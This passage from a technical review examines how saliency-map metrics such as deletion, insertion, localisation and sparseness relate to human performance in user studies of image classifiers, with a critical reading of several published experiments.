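Deletion and insertion may disagree partly because deletion rewards finding what the model needs, while insertion rewards finding what is enough for it. If a bird's beak and wing are each sufficient for the right label, revealing the beak is enough to raise the model's output for that label, but the output won't fall until both are removed. Another possible reason is that the altered images are unfamiliar to the model. *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper, 2024) finds that this unfamiliarity makes the rankings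 from both scores less reliable, and proposes changing the image with adversarial perturbations instead of replacing pixels.

Localisation measures can disagree even when somebody has already marked the right region. Suppose one map gives a score of 4 to a cell on the object and 1 to each of six background cells, while another gives 4 to a background cell and 2 to each of three cells on the object. The first map does better on the pointing game, because its highest score is on the object. The second does better if we measure the share of the total score that lies on the object, which is 60 per cent for the second map and 40 per cent for the first.

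Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia (2026), in *Unpacking the Evaluators*, tested how much such choices matter for localisation, which they call alignment. In brain scans, chest scans, and artificial images of two- and three-dimensional shapes, they marked the target as a filled region, an outline, a box and a point. They compared these markings with maps from four methods, using measures of overlap, peak position, the share of attribution inside the marking, and distance. They calculated each measure with the full map and again with only the top 10 per cent of its values.

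In their main analysis, they examine which kind of marking suits each method, and whether the answer is the same for full and cut-down maps. They measure agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. τ was 0.67 for the two-dimensional shapes, 0.42 for both the three-dimensional shapes and the brain scans, and −0.17 for the chest scans. For the chest scans, the preferred marking changed for three of the four methods.

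Someone choosing a method needs instead to compare the methods on the same marking. The published scores allow this because Karagoz and colleagues standardised them across the four methods for each marking. The table shows each method's average score over the four measures when the target was a filled region. Zero is the average of the four methods, and higher is better.

| Method | Brain scans, full map | Brain scans, top 10% | 3D shapes, full map | 3D shapes, top 10% |
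|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.14 | **1.21** | 0.30 | **0.92** |
| Guided Grad-CAM | **1.23** | 0.29 | −0.58 | 0.40 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.83 | −0.86 | **1.01** | −0.56 |
| Plain gradient | −0.54 | −0.64 | −0.73 | −0.76 |

For the three-dimensional shapes, integrated gradients falls from first to third when the evaluator discards the lower values, although the model, the images and the marked regions are the same. Across the four datasets and four kinds of marking, the best method changes in 9 of 16 cases. It changes for every marking on the brain scans but only once on the chest scans, where τ was lowest. So τ is a poor guide to whether the best method will stay the same.

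Because there are only four methods, some of these changes may reflect small differences. The top-10-per-cent cut-off is also only one option. Karagoz and colleagues found that distance measures were especially sensitive to the choice of cut-off, while the peak measure hardly changed. They recommend reporting results for several cut-offs and using several kinds of measure.

Agreement between measures doesn't prove that they work, either. Karagoz and colleagues calculated a fifth measure, the share of attribution outside the marked region, but left it out of the rankings because it is 1 minus the share inside. These two measures would always agree, even if neither reflected what helps people. The near-perfect agreement among the four RFxG scores could also come partly from similarities in how they are calculated, since all four track changes in class probabilities under the same kind of progressive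 masking.

### What a weak correlation with people can mean

Suppose an experiment ranks the six maps in the bird-classifier comparison by how well people predict the model's output after seeing them. Deletion and insertion put the maps in different orders, so at most one of them can match the human ranking exactly, but both could come close. If people did best with Score-CAM, followed by Grad-CAM++, Ablation-CAM, RISE, AM and Grad-CAM, the rank correlation with the human ranking would be 0.89 for deletion and 0.71 for insertion.

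There is a general limit. If two measures have a rank correlation of r with each other, their correlations with the same human ranking can't both be higher than

√((1 + r) / 2)

For deletion and insertion, r is 0.37, so the limit is 0.83. If r were −0.5, the limit would be 0.5, and at least one of the measures would have to be a mediocre predictor of people's performance.

The limit applies to each human outcome separately, so deletion might predict how well people simulate the model while insertion predicts how well they catch its mistakes.

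A weak correlation with people is harder to interpret than a strong disagreement between measures. In the simplest case, where a measure's errors have nothing to do with people's performance, the correlation that researchers observe is a product:

measure with people = (measure with property) × (property with people)

If faithfulness has a correlation of 0.6 with people's understanding, and a deletion score has a correlation of 0.5 with faithfulness, the experiment will find a correlation of 0.3 between the score and understanding. It will find the same correlation if the score measures faithfulness perfectly but faithfulness has a correlation of only 0.3 with understanding. Researchers should look for a better measure in the first case and a different property in the second, but they can't distinguish the two cases from this result alone. Noise in the human test, for example from participants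 guessing or from using only a few images, lowers the correlation further.

Psychologists have the same difficulty with questionnaires, and distinguish a test's reliability (whether it gives repeatable results) from its validity (whether it measures what it should). A reliable measure can still be invalid, but an unreliable one is unlikely to predict anything. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (Fresz, Loercher and Huber, 2024) applies psychometric testing to saliency measures.

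A deletion score's failure to predict how well people perform therefore doesn't show that faithfulness is useless to them, because the measure may be at fault. But if several measures with different weaknesses all fail, it becomes more likely that faithfulness itself doesn't help. Researchers can test this most directly, without these measures, by building a task in which they know the correct attributions, making some explanations wrong on purpose, and seeing whether people do worse with them.

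## The 2022 experiment on whether faithfulness scores track usefulness

Developers who choose the method with the best deletion score assume that a more faithful map will help its reader more. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021, presented at a conference in 2022) tested this assumption in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* with 1,150 recruits from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They measured how well people learned to predict the outputs of three image classifiers with the help of saliency maps. They then looked for a computed score that could have forecast the results, but the faithfulness scores they tried could not.

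### Learning to predict a classifier

The task was forward simulation with two possible answers, such as "husky" and "wolf". In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's labels, then predicted the model's labels for seven new images. They never saw the true labels.

Each participant belonged to one of eight groups. Six groups each saw maps from a different method: plain gradients, gradient × input, integrated gradients, Grad-CAM, occlusion, or SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many slightly noisy copies of an image. A baseline group saw no explanation. Because any heatmap might make people look more carefully, a control group saw maps of whatever stood out visually in the image, regardless of the model.

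The maps appeared only with the study images, because a map shown during the test might give the answer away. For example, a method that coloured the left half of the picture for "husky" and the right half for "wolf" would let everyone score 100 per cent without learning anything about the model. Hiding the maps also meant that people had to work out a rule and apply it to new images, unlike in Yin and Neubig's experiment. Participants could look back at the study images during the test so that their scores wouldn't depend on memory.

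For the two animal tasks, Colin and colleagues chose images so that the model misclassified half of them. Participants who always named the correct animal would therefore score only 50 per cent.

Participants had to pass a practice session, a quiz on the instructions and, in each round, a check that repeated one of the study images. The analysis covered 723 people, or about 30 per group in each task.

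The result for each method is a Utility score. After training on K images,

Utility-K = (accuracy of people who trained with explanations) / (accuracy of people who trained without them)

For Grad-CAM on huskies and wolves, this gives:

- round 1: 77.6 / 55.7 = 1.39
- round 2: 85.7 / 66.2 = 1.29
- round 3: 84.1 / 62.9 = 1.34

Colin and colleagues define the overall score as the area under the curve of these ratios, and averaging the three ratios gives their figure of 1.34. People who had studied Grad-CAM maps were right about 82 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for the baseline group.

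A drawback of using a ratio is that its maximum depends on the baseline. Accuracy cannot exceed 100 per cent, so the highest possible Utility was about 1.6 on this task but only about 1.3 on the leaf task, where the baseline group scored 75 per cent.

### Three tasks with different winners

The husky classifier was trained on biased photographs and relied on the background (snow or grass), a simple bias that the maps could reveal. The leaf classifier separated two plant families that laypeople don't know and can't tell apart by leaf shape. The third classifier, a standard ImageNet network, often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and participants had to predict its mistakes. Scores in bold are significantly better than scores with no explanation.

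| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | **1.13** | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | **1.11** | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | **1.20** | **1.13** | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | **1.22** | 1.10 | 0.92 |

Grad-CAM had the clearest benefit on huskies (p < 0.001), followed by occlusion (p = 0.01) and SmoothGrad (p = 0.034). On leaves, plain gradients (p = 0.004), SmoothGrad (p = 0.007) and integrated gradients (p = 0.03) helped. No method helped with the foxes. Groups of 30 could miss a small benefit, but none of the six scores was above 1.00, so there is no sign of one.

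Only SmoothGrad helped significantly on both of the first two tasks. Plain gradients tied for last on the first task and for first on the second. Colin and colleagues suggest that which methods help depends on the size of the clue. Grad-CAM and occlusion mark large areas, which suits a patch of snow. Plain gradients show the snow as scattered specks but can pick out the veins and edges of a leaf.

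Across the six methods, Utility on huskies correlates at only 0.18 with Utility on leaves. By the limit given in the previous section, a proxy metric that gave each method the same score on both tasks could not correlate above 0.77 with Utility on both, so a good proxy would have to account for the task.

Colin and colleagues also infer from the control group that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The evidence is weak. The control group did slightly worse than the baseline group on the two animal tasks and slightly better on the leaf task, and the paper doesn't report any of these differences as significant.

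### Faithfulness, complexity and similarity

Colin and colleagues then compared Utility with three computed properties of the maps. They measured faithfulness as 1 minus the deletion score, so that higher is better. This score was weakly related to Utility, and possibly negatively, since some of the least useful methods on huskies and leaves were among the most faithful by this measure. In an appendix they also tried insertion and μFidelity, but neither predicted Utility any better. μFidelity tests whether the total attribution of a random group of pixels matches the drop in output when those pixels are removed.

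They measured each map's complexity by its file size as a JPEG, since smooth blobs compress into smaller files than speckle does. On huskies, simpler maps were clearly more useful. The leaf results were inconclusive, and on foxes there was no usefulness to predict. These results don't settle the dispute about minimality in the saliency-card interviews, because a blob covering half the picture can make a smaller file than a few hundred scattered pixels.

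The third property was how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. Colin and colleagues cut out the patches that each method marked as most important and compared the two classes' patches using LPIPS, a neural-network measure that approximates people's judgements of visual similarity. The maps helped less when the patches were more alike, and this was the strongest result. On the foxes, the two classes' patches were highly similar for all six methods.

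They conclude that saliency maps show *where* a model looks but not *what* it uses there. If a map highlights snow in one picture and grass in another, the viewer can see the difference. If it highlights the ears of both foxes, the viewer still doesn't know whether the model responds to pointed ears, narrow ears or some other feature. On this view, making maps more faithful won't help with the foxes, because even a perfectly faithful map doesn't show which feature of the ears the model uses.

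### Does missing "what" information explain the failure?

Within individual tasks, the published similarity values correlate with Utility at −0.97 on huskies and −0.62 on leaves. The correlation across all 18 points is −0.75, but about three-quarters of the pooled covariance comes from differences between tasks rather than between methods on the same task. There are only three tasks, and they differ in many ways besides similarity, including the images and how well people do without help.

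Colin and colleagues suggest that maps may stop being useful above a certain level of similarity, but their results are evidence against a fixed threshold. Integrated gradients still helped significantly on leaves, where its similarity was 0.411, just above the highest value on the foxes (0.41).

They also proposed this explanation after faithfulness and complexity had failed to account for the fox results, so it needs a new test. If people lack "what" information, supplying it should help most with the foxes.

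The same four researchers, with others, ran something close to that test in *CRAFT* (2022). Their method identifies recurring patterns in a network's internal activations and shows people example crops of each, with maps of where it appears. Utility rose to 1.53 on huskies, compared with 1.34 for Grad-CAM, and to 1.15 on leaves. On foxes it was 0.87, lower than for any of the six attribution methods. ACE, an older method that also shows patterns, scored 0.78.

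Perhaps the crops didn't convey the right "what", or perhaps the fox classifier's mistakes have many unrelated causes. In the second case, no explanation of 15 examples could reveal a single rule behind the mistakes, whereas the husky classifier follows a rule that people can state in a sentence.

Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VisionLogic*, repeated the procedure with 465 participants, replacing the leaves with otters and beavers because the leaf images were no longer available. Their own method also shows visual patterns, but first checks that blurring a region switches off the internal feature that the region is supposed to explain. The method scored 1.25 on huskies and 0.98 on foxes, and again nothing beat the baseline on foxes. But the baseline group was right about 86 per cent of the time on foxes, compared with 60 per cent in the original experiment, which left much less room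 for improvement.

The most worrying result is the drop in CRAFT's score on huskies, from 1.53 to 0.89. Geng and colleagues adapted the images, recruited new participants and changed the display to put boxes around the relevant regions. Any of these changes could explain the drop. A score that varies this much between two versions of a task is an unreliable target for a proxy metric. Geng and colleagues also found that participants' accuracies were too skewed for the standard statistical tests that Colin and colleagues had used, so they switched to rank-based tests.

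### What six methods can show about faithfulness

Six methods per task are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. If the observed correlation were zero, the true value could plausibly be anywhere between −0.81 and 0.81. Adding the other tasks helps less than adding the same number of independent points would, because the same six methods appear in each task.

The methods also differ in ways other than faithfulness, such as how coarse their maps are. If coarse maps happen to have worse deletion scores but make snow easier to see, faithfulness will look harmful in the husky task even if it is helpful in itself. Colin and colleagues write that focusing too heavily on faithfulness seems to come at the expense of usefulness. This goes further than their data allow, because nobody in the experiment saw more and less faithful versions of the same map.

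Deletion was the only faithfulness measure in the main comparison, and it could give speckled maps better scores just because removing scattered pixels makes the image unnatural. The two measures in the appendix make it less likely that the result is specific to deletion, though they also alter the image.

The experiment is still a good reason not to choose a method by its deletion score alone.

### Localisation scores and human-AI teams

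Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) had asked a similar question about localisation in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*. They tested whether people could tell when a classifier was right, a different skill from predicting its output. Their 320 lay participants saw an image, the model's label and its confidence, then accepted or rejected the label. Half worked with everyday ImageNet categories and half with 120 dog breeds. A third of the images contained tiny alterations designed to fool the classifier.

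Some participants also saw a map from Grad-CAM or from extremal perturbation, which searches for the small region that best preserves the model's score. Others saw either a map from an object detector that ran independently of the classifier or three similar training images with the predicted label. The table gives the average percentage of correct decisions.

| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dogs |
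|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Object detector's map | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar images | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, the three kinds of map did not differ significantly, so the one that ignored the classifier was about as good as the two that explained it. Similar images did significantly better than Grad-CAM. In a follow-up with eleven machine-learning researchers, the six who saw similar images were right 76.7 per cent of the time, while the five who saw Grad-CAM maps were right 68.0 per cent of the time.

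On dogs, both extremal perturbation and showing similar images made people significantly worse at judging the model's labels, because they accepted more of the wrong ones. When the model had mislabelled an unaltered photograph of a dog, people rejected the label 42 per cent of the time with only the confidence score, and 32 per cent of the time with extremal perturbation.

Nguyen and colleagues then compared each map's localisation scores with people's accuracy on that image. The scores came from the pointing game and two measures of the map's overlap with a box that annotators had drawn around the object. The correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, and between −0.12 and 0.07 in every other case.

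These correlations concern localisation and compare images within one method, while those of Colin and colleagues, often cited with them, concern faithfulness and compare methods. The localisation correlations also cover only images that the model had labelled correctly, so they can't show whether better-placed maps help people catch errors.

The measurements of human accuracy were noisy too, because only about two people judged each image with a given kind of map. An image's accuracy was therefore usually 0, 50 or 100 per cent. Suppose the average accuracy of two people correlates at 0.6 with that of a large crowd. Then even a perfect predictor of the crowd's accuracy would show a correlation of only 0.6, and an observed correlation of 0.22 would correspond to a true one of about 0.37, which would make localisation a poor but still somewhat useful guide to human accuracy.

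After a pilot, Nguyen and colleagues dropped plain gradients, integrated gradients and SHAP from their main study because the maps seemed too noisy to be useful. But in the experiment by Colin and colleagues, plain gradients and integrated gradients were among the three methods that helped with leaves.

### A small gain in predicting cats and horses

An earlier experiment found that saliency maps can change what people notice without helping them much. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with technical backgrounds whether a network would detect the cat or horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants could study twelve similar examples, half of which the network had got wrong. Half the participants saw maps from layer-wise relevance propagation beside the examples. As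 in the 2022 experiment, nobody saw a map for the photograph they were asked about.

People with maps were right 60.7 per cent of the time and people without them 55.1 per cent (p = 0.045), a difference of less than one photograph out of 14. The maps had a much larger effect on what people wrote about the network. Of the features that people with maps listed as ones the network was sensitive to, 84 per cent were things a map can highlight, such as ears and legs, compared with 55 per cent in the group without maps. People without maps more often mentioned properties of the whole picture, such as colour.

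That shift could do harm if the network depends on contrast or lighting, which a heatmap can't highlight. Alqaraawi and colleagues add that a map doesn't show how much the score would fall if a feature were absent, so they had already described part of the where-versus-what problem.

Participants in all conditions were bad at anticipating errors. They predicted the network would be right in 67 per cent of cases, but it was right in 43 per cent. When it missed an animal that was there, they predicted the miss 37 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. A map is little help in such cases because it marks only the evidence the network found.

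The experiment used only one attribution method, so it couldn't compare faithfulness scores with people's performance. That method was chosen because most people in the pilot had preferred its maps to LIME's.

### What later designs had to fix

All three experiments used image networks from the mid-2010s, but the pattern they found has proved common. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps and found that the maps often had no effect on people's performance or even worsened it. The effects depended on what the task required of people, and surprisingly little on the choice of explanation method. Müller also writes that computed metrics typically diverge from the results of user studies. This isn't independent confirmation, because the evidence cited includes both Colin and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues.

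Repeating the 2022 experiment with more methods would be affordable. Researchers would need about 29 methods to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5. Colin and colleagues put the cost of testing one method on one task at $50, so testing all 29 on one task would cost about $1,450. Finding 29 methods that differ enough to be worth comparing would be harder, and the correlation would still not separate the effect of faithfulness from the effects of coarseness and other differences between the methods. Making explanations wrong on purpose avoids this problem, and Baer and colleagues ran such a test in 2026.

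Some researchers have tried to avoid recruiting people. *ConSim* (2025) keeps the same procedure but has a language model study the examples and then predict the explained model's outputs. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that such simulators can bypass the explanations. If a simulator predicts correctly without using the explanation, its accuracy doesn't show whether the explanation would help a person.

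Later studies also needed participants with a reason to care about the answer. The crowdworkers in the 2022 experiment earned $1.40 for five to eight minutes' work and had no stake in understanding how a network distinguishes two kinds of fox. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that the best explanation for a novice may not be the best for an expert.

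## The 2025 comparison of three saliency maps by trust, understanding and metrics

An explanation can score well on a metric without improving people's performance or earning their trust. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, preprint, April 2025) compared three kinds of map on metrics, performance and trust. Participants trusted the maps about equally and performed best with Grad-CAM, but Guided Backpropagation scored best on most of the metrics.

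### Twelve classes and two tasks

Kares and colleagues recruited graduates in information and communication technology because they may end up assessing AI models at work. The study took about 28 minutes and paid £6. Of the 175 people who finished it, 168 remained after exclusions according to the paper's text, but 166 according to its results tables. About half had no experience with saliency maps.

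Each person saw only one kind of map: Grad-CAM's soft blobs, LIME's patches or Guided Backpropagation's outlines. Guided Backpropagation is a variant of plain gradients that keeps only positive values as the gradient passes back through the network.

The classifier was ResNet-50, and the researchers picked 12 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes at random. For each class, participants studied three photographs with their maps and estimated what percentage of that class the classifier gets right. They then looked at six more photographs of the class and predicted which ones the classifier would get right.

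Before collecting data, Kares and colleagues registered predictions that Guided Backpropagation would do best on both ratings and performance, reasoning that human perception favors edges over surfaces. They later found the literature on this more divided than they had thought, and changed the predictions to open questions.

### Equal ratings, unequal performance

The ratings below run from 1 to 5. The last two rows are errors, so lower is better.

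| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Trust in the maps | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
| Trust in the classifier | 3.22 | 3.19 | 3.27 |
| Trustworthiness of the classifier | 3.74 | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| Error in estimated accuracy (percentage points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong judgements of single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |

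None of the differences in ratings was significant. For satisfaction, the confidence intervals also make a difference of more than about a third of a point from Grad-CAM unlikely, which is stronger evidence of similar ratings than non-significance alone. But no participant saw two kinds of map side by side, and rating one map in isolation can hide a preference. In earlier studies cited by Kares and colleagues, people tended to prefer Grad-CAM to LIME.

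The accuracy estimates did differ. Those of Guided Backpropagation users were off by 2.2 points more than those of Grad-CAM users (p = 0.03), and those of LIME users by 3.2 points more than Grad-CAM users' (p < 0.01). Guided Backpropagation and LIME did not differ significantly from each other. For single photographs, only Grad-CAM and LIME differed significantly, by about two mistakes in 72 judgements.

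People also seem to have overestimated how well they understood the task. After two practice rounds, 96 per cent agreed at least somewhat that they had a good understanding of how to evaluate a classifier with saliency maps. They then misjudged the classifier's accuracy by 18 to 21 points.

Kares and colleagues used deletion, insertion and five other metrics. Monotonicity puts pixels back in order of importance and correlates the model's probability with the map's values. Sparseness and entropy are both meant to capture minimality. Average sensitivity measures how much the map changes when the input changes slightly, and the energy pointing game measures localisation by the share of attribution inside the annotators' boxes. The arrows show which direction the paper treats as better.

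| Metric | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion ↑ | **0.901** | 0.850 | 0.874 |
| Deletion ↓ | 0.127 | **0.069** | 0.128 |
| Monotonicity ↑ | 0.734 | **0.830** | 0.486 |
| Sparseness ↓ | **0.428** | 0.808 | 0.556 |
| Entropy ↓ | 10.49 | **9.30** | 10.11 |
| Average sensitivity ↓ | 0.910 | 1.673 | **0.901** |
| Energy pointing game ↑ | 0.39 | **0.44** | 0.41 |

Guided Backpropagation ranks first on four of the seven metrics and Grad-CAM on two. A developer who chose the method with the most first places would therefore have rejected the one that people used best, much as in the 2022 experiment on faithfulness.

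Kares and colleagues suggest that Guided Backpropagation may suit regulatory audits, where faithfulness matters most, though they call the evidence inconclusive. I would be more reluctant to suggest this, because none of the seven metrics tests whether the map changes when the model does. That test matters for maps that resemble an edge detector's output.

### What a group without maps would have shown

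Most of the studies that Müller discussed compared saliency maps to having no explanation. Kares and colleagues didn't include a group without explanations, so their results can rank the three maps but can't show that any of them helped.

An error of 18 points may be worse than a blind guess. If the classifier's accuracy on the twelve classes rose in even steps from 40 to 100 per cent, someone who ignored the photographs and answered 70 every time would be off by 16.4 points on average, a smaller error than any of the three groups made. The real accuracies may be more spread out, which would make the maps look better by comparison.

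The judgements of single photographs have the same problem. Kares and colleagues describe error rates of 37 to 40 per cent as slightly better than chance, taking chance to be 50 per cent. But if the classifier got 54 of the 72 photographs right, a participant who always answered "correct" would have an error rate of only 25 per cent.

The displays also differed: Grad-CAM's colours lay over a clearly visible photograph, LIME's lay over a faint one, and Guided Backpropagation's maps had no photograph behind them. Everyone could see the original above the map, but people in the LIME and Guided Backpropagation groups had to match the two pictures by eye. Kares and colleagues acknowledge that this might explain part of Grad-CAM's advantage, but add that the effect may be small, since people didn't rate Grad-CAM any higher. However, ratings in this study didn't reflect the differences in performance,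 so they are weak evidence that the effect was small.

### Which metrics went with smaller errors

Kares and colleagues then asked whether a metric could predict, within one kind of map, the classes on which people would estimate accuracy well. They averaged each metric over the three maps shown for a class, then fitted 21 models, one for each combination of metric and group, to predict the error in estimated accuracy. The models left out the judgements of single photographs.

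| Metric | Better score went with smaller errors | Better score went with larger errors |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | for some maps | none |
| Energy pointing game | Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation | none |
| Insertion | none | LIME |
| Monotonicity | none | Guided Backpropagation |
| Entropy | Guided Backpropagation | Grad-CAM |
| Sparseness (lower taken as better) | Grad-CAM, not significant | Guided Backpropagation, LIME |
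| Average sensitivity (lower taken as better) | none | for some maps |

Kares and colleagues call several of these results counterintuitive and conclude that the metrics can't replace user studies. They consider deletion and localisation the most promising metrics, though only for particular kinds of map.

The researchers expected people to do better with maps that barely react to small changes in the image, but found the reverse. They suggest that a sensitive map lets people see how it responds to the smallest changes. But participants saw only one map per photograph and never saw an altered copy, so they could not have observed this. The association must come from some other difference between the classes or their maps.

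### The direction of the sparseness score

Kares and colleagues seem to have read the sparseness score backwards, which would explain why the sparseness results look odd. They describe the score as the number of non-zero values in the map, so a low score would mean a concise map. But they say they took the code from Quantus, a software library of evaluation metrics. Quantus measures sparseness with a Gini index, the statistic economists use for income inequality, and higher scores are better.

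The library credits the metric to Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, who used the index to show that training a network to resist tiny malicious changes to its inputs makes its attributions sparser. The index is high when a few features hold most of the attribution, just as it is high in a country where a few people hold most of the income. With x₍ᵢ₎ for the i-th smallest absolute attribution and n for the number of features:

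Gini = 2 × Σ i·x₍ᵢ₎ / (n × Σ x₍ᵢ₎) − (n + 1)/n

Entropy runs the other way. DEEL's *Complexity*, a documentation page for another set of evaluation metrics, gives the formula, in which pᵢ is feature i's share of the total absolute attribution:

Entropy = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

A map that spreads its attribution evenly has high entropy, and one that puts everything on a single feature has an entropy of zero. The attributions from the small model in the first section show the two metrics moving in opposite directions:

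| Attributions | Gini index | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 1 | 0.17 | 1.04 |
| 2, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.87 |
| 2, 0, 0 | 0.67 | 0 |

The same thing happens in the results of Kares and colleagues. By entropy, Guided Backpropagation has the most concentrated maps, followed by LIME and then Grad-CAM. Sparseness, which also measures minimality, gives the same order if a higher score means a sparser map, but the reverse order if a lower score does.

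The size of the numbers is further evidence. A score of 0.428 can't be a count of non-zero pixels, though it could be a proportion. If an average of 42.8 per cent of the pixels in a Grad-CAM map were non-zero, a map of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual size for ResNet-50, would have about 21,500 of them. Its entropy, using natural logarithms, would be at most log(21,500), or about 9.98, which it would reach if all those pixels had equal values. The reported average for Grad-CAM is 10.49, so at that image size the score can't be the proportion of non-zero pixels. An entropy of 10.49 corresponds to attribution spread evenly over about 72 per cent of the image, while the entropy for Guided Backpropagation corresponds to about 22 per cent. This fits the look of the maps, since Grad-CAM's soft blobs cover more of the image than Guided Backpropagation's thin outlines.

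Reversing the arrow would move one win in the metric table from Grad-CAM to Guided Backpropagation. Guided Backpropagation would then lead on five of the seven metrics, and Grad-CAM only on insertion. This would slightly strengthen the paper's main finding, that users favour a different method from the one that scores best on the metrics.

Kares and colleagues found that "better" sparseness scores went with larger errors for Guided Backpropagation and LIME, and took this to mean that people did worse with more concise maps. But if the "better" scores were just the lower ones, they belonged to the more diffuse maps. In that case, people did better with concise maps, as the researchers had originally expected, and two of the counterintuitive results disappear. The favourable result for Grad-CAM would become unfavourable, but it wasn't significant in either direction.

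After this correction, the sparseness and entropy results are also consistent within each group for which the paper describes both. Concentrated maps are associated with smaller errors for Guided Backpropagation and larger errors for Grad-CAM, though only the entropy result is significant for Grad-CAM. Before the correction, the two metrics gave conflicting results in both groups.

The paper's statement that "higher Sparseness was associated with less understanding" is ambiguous, because "higher" could mean a higher raw score rather than a better one. If it does, concentrated Guided Backpropagation maps would be associated with larger errors when measured by sparseness but smaller errors when measured by entropy. However, the paper also lists sparseness among the metrics whose association with understanding was in the wrong direction, which makes sense only if "higher" meant better. Refitting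 the coefficients with the raw scores would show which reading is correct.

Kares and colleagues warn that developers may have to choose between optimising for complexity metrics and for human understanding. Reversing the arrow removes much of the evidence for this warning. The entropy result for Grad-CAM still supports it, since people did better with the more diffuse maps. This may be because minimality helps with outlines and patches but not with blobs, or because the classes with diffuse Grad-CAM maps were easier to judge.

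### Twelve classes treated as hundreds of observations

The second possibility is hard to rule out because the models included a random effect for participants, which allows for people who are generally better or worse at estimating, but none for classes. About 55 people in each group rated 12 classes, giving roughly 660 estimates per group. But everyone in a group saw the same maps, so each metric took only 12 different values per group.

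Some classes are harder than others for reasons unrelated to the maps. Someone who always answers 70 without looking at anything will be off by 3 points on some classes and 30 on others. A metric that happens to be high on the easy classes will therefore seem to predict good performance, and adding participants will make this false association look more certain.

Psychologists call this the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* (Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni, 2017) studied it in brain-imaging experiments, where many people often view the same few pictures. In its simulations, ignoring the differences between pictures caused the most harm when there were many participants and few pictures. With 64 participants, 16 pictures and moderate differences between the pictures, the standard analysis gave effects about three times as large, relative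 to their uncertainty, as an analysis that accounted for those differences.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter for the saliency maps. Suppose 10 per cent of the variation in people's errors, after allowing for differences between participants, comes from the class. With n people rating each class, the model then understates the variance of a metric's effect by a factor of

1 + (n − 1) × 0.1

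For n = 55 this is 6.4, so the standard error is too small by a factor of about 2.5. A metric with no real effect would then reach p < 0.05 about 44 per cent of the time instead of 5 per cent, so we would expect around nine false positives in 21 models. The 10 per cent is an assumption, but a modest one. Even a well-calibrated analysis would produce about one false positive in 21 models.

If researchers instead compared the 12 class averages directly, a metric would need a correlation of about 0.58 with people's errors to reach significance.

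This problem affects the comparison between Grad-CAM and the other methods less, because all three groups judged the same classes. An unusually hard class raised the errors of all three. Grad-CAM may still have suited these twelve classes better than it would suit another twelve.

### What is left for localisation and deletion

Kares and colleagues single out localisation and deletion because neither had an association in the wrong direction. If the arrow marking whether higher or lower sparseness is better were reversed, sparseness would have no significant association in the wrong direction either. It would then belong with the other two, having favourable associations for two of the three kinds of map.

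Localisation had some earlier support from the weak correlations that Nguyen and colleagues found for Grad-CAM on ImageNet. (Kares and colleagues say their result contrasts with a finding by Colin and colleagues about localisation, but the work of Colin and colleagues concerned faithfulness, as the paper's own literature review correctly states.)

The instructions may have created part of the association, because they taught participants to estimate accuracy from localisation, which they might not have done on their own. Participants read that highlights on an animal's distinctive features suggest a classifier that works well, and that highlights elsewhere suggest poor performance. A comprehension question then asked what a highlighted background implies, and the only correct answer was "not performing well". Anyone who failed the comprehension questions twice had to leave the study.

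This rule works when the classifier does badly on classes where it uses the background, but fails when the background is a reliable cue. If ResNet-50 was accurate on most of the twelve classes, people who followed the rule would have rated it lower wherever the map highlighted areas outside the object, and their errors would have been largest where localisation was worst. The metric would then identify maps that mislead people who use this rule. That could be useful, but it is much narrower than predicting how well people understand a classifier.

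The score also depends on the size of the object. A map that spread its attribution evenly over the picture would score 0.39 if the boxes covered 39 per cent of it. Classes of large objects therefore tend to score well with any method, and they may also be easier to judge.

Deletion has a different weakness, which is that its score depends partly on the model's confidence. The deletion curve starts at the model's probability for the intact image, and the insertion curve ends there, so both areas tend to be larger for classes the model is sure of. A larger area means a worse deletion score but a better insertion score. If participants underrated the classifier most on those classes, their errors would be smaller where deletion scores were good and larger where insertion scores were good, even if the maps had no effect. Kares and colleagues report this pattern, although the insertion result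 appears only for LIME. Dividing each area by the model's original probability would remove much of this effect.

People estimated accuracy best with Grad-CAM, yet it ranks last of the three methods on the energy pointing game and well behind Guided Backpropagation on deletion. A developer who used either metric to choose between methods would have chosen wrongly here, though a metric could still be useful for finding individual maps that are likely to mislead.

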